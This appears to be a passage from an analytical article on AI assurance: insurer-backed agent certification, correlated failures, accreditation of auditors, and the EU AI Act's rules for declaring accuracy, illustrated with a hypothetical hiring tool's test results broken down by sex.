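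Insurers had little information to start from. Kvist and co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that existing policies generally did not mention AI, so it was unclear what they covered. Dattani added that companies often write off small losses, so insurers never see them. AIUC therefore uses simulated attacks in place of past claims.

Simulated attacks can show how often attacks on an agent succeed, but the cost also depends on how often real attacks happen and how much damage each does. If 2% of attacks succeed, an agent that faces ten attacks a year would suffer one successful attack every five years on average, while an agent that faces 10,000 would suffer 200 a year.

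Agents that share a model or a platform can also fail together, which makes their losses harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes them all fail at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

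A few years with few claims would therefore be weak evidence that the certificates work. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification, so their agents might fail less often even without it. It would be more informative to compare claims per million conversations between agents with good and mediocre test results that do similar jobs and have similar cover. AIUC and its partner insurers are well placed to collect those figures, and publishing them would answer the critics far better than a historical comparison.

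### Who checks the assessors

In accreditation, an outside body assesses whether a firm can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially. BMTA, a trade association, reported in January 2026 that the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, had granted BSI the first accreditation for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001. According to UKAS, the accreditation confirms that BSI has "the competence, impartiality and consistent approach" to do this work. It does not mean that UKAS has examined any certified company's AI.

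AIUC accredits its own auditors, so AIUC-1 lacks this outside check. Some of those auditors are accredited for other work, as BSI is for ISO/IEC 42001. This accreditation is some evidence of general competence, but it does not cover AIUC's technical tests, which the auditors do not run. Singapore's new programme for accrediting AI testers comes closer to the missing check. The White House accord requires external auditors but does not define who qualifies.

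A more established body, the AICPA, entered the field in October 2026, when it launched an assurance certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

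Accountants have long experience with independence rules, and their involvement could make AIUC's audits more rigorous. But AIUC would still have its main conflict of interest if it continued to run the tests and profit from the insurance. Few accountants are likely to know whether 400 simulated attacks are enough, so they would have to rely on technical specialists.

BSI launched its own schemes in the same month, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and risk management for AI products (Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language-model scheme is the closest to a performance test. BSI's staff test a company's adapted version of a model in realistic uses, against "defined, measurable criteria". The sales page, BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, does not give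 those criteria or any pass mark. Buyers should ask for both when told that a product has been assessed.

Germany's TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, plan to launch a joint certification programme for AI systems in 2027, with three kinds of test. The police in Baden-Württemberg and two companies took part in the pilot, and TÜV will use the experience to settle its final criteria (Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*).

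### Weak spots in the British market

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered accrediting assurance firms but decided that the market was not ready. It counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, with a combined value of about £1 billion in 2024, but it could not tell how good their services were. None of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

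Assurance firms struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and technical standards, and it was unclear what mix of skills the work required. They also had trouble getting information from the companies they assessed, which worried about revealing trade secrets or creating security risks. Some tests need only documents, while others need full access to a model's inner workings. The government also found that there was too little funding and collaboration to develop new test methods.

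The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for accrediting firms because their services varied so much. It also considered certifying particular methods, such as a way of running a performance test. This could make services more consistent, but it might give the false impression that experts agreed on the best method. It could also be slow. According to the roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, took an average of six months to a year.

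AIUC avoids that delay by updating its standard every quarter. It can do this because it does not need agreement from an international committee, but it means buyers rely on a single company's judgement of which tests matter.

The UK government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. Sharron Gunn, vice-chair of its assurance consortium, hopes that members of the new profession will eventually hold registrations and certifications, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Professional registration could make assessors more willing to refuse a client who wants a bad result removed, because they could lose their registration if they agreed, but it would do less to solve the problem of access.

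## The EU AI Act's duty to declare accuracy

A company buying an AI agent sees the seller's test results only if the seller agrees to share them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state how accurate those systems are. Providers are the companies that develop the systems and place them on the market. High-risk uses include law enforcement, choosing job applicants and assessing credit. The category also covers AI in some products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices.

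The Act does not say how accurate a system must be, and it leaves out several details buyers need to interpret an accuracy figure. European standards should fill some of these gaps, but the one on accuracy is late. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### What providers will have to disclose

The main rule is *Article 15* in the European Commission's official online text of the Act. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, instructions for use that declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

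Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that "accuracy" here has a broader meaning than the share of decisions that are correct. When the Commission requested standards, it explained that the word covers how well a system does the task it was designed for. A provider can therefore declare sensitivity, positive predictive value or another measure, as long as it can justify the choice.

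The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy, according to the Commission's *Article 13*. The provider must include results for particular groups of people and information about the test data only "when appropriate".

Regulators can see more than buyers can. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a provider must put in its technical documentation, including the software version, the main characteristics of the test data, the reasons for choosing the metrics, dated and signed test reports, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. Providers keep this file for authorities and outside assessors, and the Act gives buyers no right to read it.

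Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. This meets the UK government's definition of performance testing, although each provider chooses its own pass mark.

### Two declarations for the same tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends the highest scorers for interview. Its instructions could say:

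> This system is 92% accurate.

An employer can't tell from this what counts as a correct decision or which applicants the company tested. If one applicant in ten was qualified, a tool that rejected everybody would have been 90% accurate. A more useful declaration of the same result might read:

> We tested version 3.2, which recommends applicants who score 70 or more. The test covered 5,000 people who applied for office jobs at three employers in Spain and Germany in 2026. We counted each person once and used none of their applications in training. Two recruiters who could not see the scores judged each applicant, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 500 applicants qualified. The system recommended 300 of these (60%, give or take 4 percentage points) and 200 of the other 4,500 (4.4%, give or take 0.6). We have not tested it on applications for manual jobs.

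The company would add the results by group, with their margins of error:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 200 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 50% (±7) | 67% (±5) |
| Other applicants recommended | 3.3% (±0.8) | 5.2% (±0.8) |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The tool misses half of the qualified women but only a third of the qualified men. This gap of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overall accuracy is the same for both groups because the tool also recommends fewer unqualified women. It makes 160 mistakes on 2,000 women and 240 on 3,000 men, which is 8% in each case. A provider could therefore report accuracy separately for women and men and still hide the gap.

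An employer can also use the longer declaration to estimate what share of recommendations will be right. In the test, 300 of 500 recommendations (60%) were right. With the same error rates, about 22% would be right at an employer where only 2% of applicants are qualified.

The declaration also reveals a weakness in the test, which is that the reference outcome, the answer the tester treats as correct, is the recruiters' opinion. If the recruiters undervalued older applicants, a tool that copied them would score well. An employer that knows this can ask whether the people the tool recommends go on to do the job well.

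The Act plainly requires only some of these details:

| Item | Instructions for the buyer | File for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Level of accuracy and metrics | Required | Required |
| Circumstances that could affect accuracy | Required | Required as part of the system's limitations |
| Test population | "When appropriate" | Required |
| Results by group | "When appropriate" | Required |
| Software version | Not listed | Required |
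| Reference outcome | Not listed | Not listed for test data |
| Operating threshold | Not listed | Not listed |
| Margin of error | Not listed | Not listed |

A regulator could argue that the general wording covers some of the missing items. The instructions must be "complete, correct and clear" and, where applicable, help the deployer interpret the system's output. An employer can hardly interpret a score of 68 without knowing that the threshold is 70. But until a standard, official guidance or a court settles the point, a provider can argue that it has complied without stating the threshold.

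The duty to report results by group has a similar gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Act asks for accuracy by group but does not explicitly require providers to report different metrics separately, so the provider of the hiring tool might write only "92% for women, 92% for men" in its file. However, the file must also give the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", so an authority would have good grounds to ask for the two error rates.

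Even a conscientious provider will struggle to measure accuracy for small groups. If women over 55 made up 3% of the applicants in the test, and a tenth of them were qualified, the provider would have only about 15 qualified women over 55 from which to estimate the share the tool finds. The margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way.

### Who checks the figure

The provider of the hiring tool checks its own compliance. According to the Commission's *Article 43*, so do providers of AI systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including education, employment and credit. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product complies. No outsider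 has to read the test reports before the tool goes on sale.

Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, are subject to stricter rules. Providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has recognised for this purpose, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. For systems meant for police or immigration authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedures in their existing laws, which often involve a notified body.

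According to the Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. The Commission can extend this outside assessment to hiring tools and the other systems that providers check themselves. I think hiring tools are a good candidate, because rejected applicants have no contract with the provider and may not know that a tool scored them.

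A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers use the system. If the system continues to learn, the provider need not repeat the assessment for changes it described in the original one.

Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor a system after sale. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes this monitoring as a set of processes and tools for collecting data from the system. The provider must include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

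Monitoring the hiring tool would be difficult because employers hear nothing more about the applicants they reject. To find out whether the tool still misses 40% of qualified applicants, recruiters would have to read a random sample of rejected applications. The provider would need its customers' help to arrange this.

### The standards meant to supply the detail

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may use other methods, but must then show that those methods satisfy the law.

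EN 18286 was the first standard published for the Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it took effect on 14 October 2026 after the Commission published the reference. But the standard covers quality management, the subject of Article 17, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, compliance with it shows how a company organises its work, but not whether the company's hiring tool finds qualified applicants.

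The draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. National standards bodies have collected comments on the draft, and Serbia's consultation closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The draft standard on cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.

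In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard if the comment stage goes well. They will then leave any comments from that stage for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers will get standards sooner, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

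Testers can already use ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for measuring the performance of classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories). It defines metrics such as precision, recall and AUC. It also covers how to keep test data separate from training data and how to check whether a difference between two classifiers is statistically significant. The hiring company could use it to calculate and report most of the figures in the longer declaration. But it does not set a pass mark, and following it does not give the legal presumption that following a harmonised standard does.

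Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide for use until the European standards arrive. It covers the choice of metrics, statistical significance and model cards, and one of its two running examples is a system for promoting employees. It also tells providers to set minimum accuracy levels beforehand and keep the system above them.

### The missing pass mark

A duty to be "appropriately" accurate arguably gives a regulator little to enforce. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that providers may settle for superficial tests that ignore the harm a system could do. They doubt that the coming standards will solve this, because standards bodies usually avoid value judgements and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates.

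The usual reply is that no single number could suit every use. A tool that finds 60% of qualified applicants might be acceptable to an employer with plenty of good candidates, but a skin cancer detector that found 60% of melanomas would be dangerous. EU product laws generally state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards, so that the law does not go out of date when the technology changes. A fixed number would also be easy to game, because a provider that had to reach 90% could choose easier test cases.

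This is a good argument against one number for all systems, but it doesn't rule out separate requirements for each use. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes a middle position, recommending standards for individual areas of risk, with compulsory metrics or procedures where the known risks justify them. For hiring tools, such a standard could require providers to report the share of qualified applicants the tool misses in each group, without setting a maximum.

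Providers could also publish the pass mark they set under Article 9 and explain why they chose it. An employer could then see whether the provider had aimed to find 60% of qualified applicants or had aimed for 80% and failed. The instructions must already state the level of accuracy "against which" the provider tested the system, which may well mean the pass mark.

### The case for and against the delay

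The high-risk rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems the Act needs. Applying the rules anyway would have raised costs and encouraged different interpretations in different countries. A small provider might have paid for one set of tests in 2026 and then another once the accuracy standard came out.

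But job applicants will wait another 16 months for protections the EU agreed on in 2024. The argument about standards is also weaker for the duty to declare accuracy than for the rest of the package. A provider that has tested its product already knows its error rates, threshold and software version, and could print them in the instructions now. Without a common method, buyers would have trouble comparing two providers' figures, but they would at least know what each provider had measured. The EU could have kept the earlier date for this one duty.

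The delay also gives providers more time to sell products that escape the rules. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools used by private employers have no such deadline. Most software changes often, so many providers will probably lose the exemption eventually. Until then, some may put off improvements that would bring their product under the Act.

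Even so, the EU has kept its requirement to declare accuracy, while the US government is ending its label requirement for predictive tools in hospital software. American advertising law generally doesn't require companies to publish an accuracy figure.

### What developers of general-purpose models owe

The Act's main duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Article 53 requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Developers must also tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations.

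Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Office a safety report on each such model. The Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine developers that break them.

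These evaluations mainly cover what a model can do and what large-scale harm it could cause, and the detailed results go to a regulator. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model must still test the whole product, but the Act entitles it to a written agreement with the model's developer on the information and technical access it needs.

If the same company makes both the model and the hiring tool, the AI Office will supervise both instead of leaving the tool to a national authority. The company must already evaluate its model, but it does not have to declare the tool's accuracy until December 2027.
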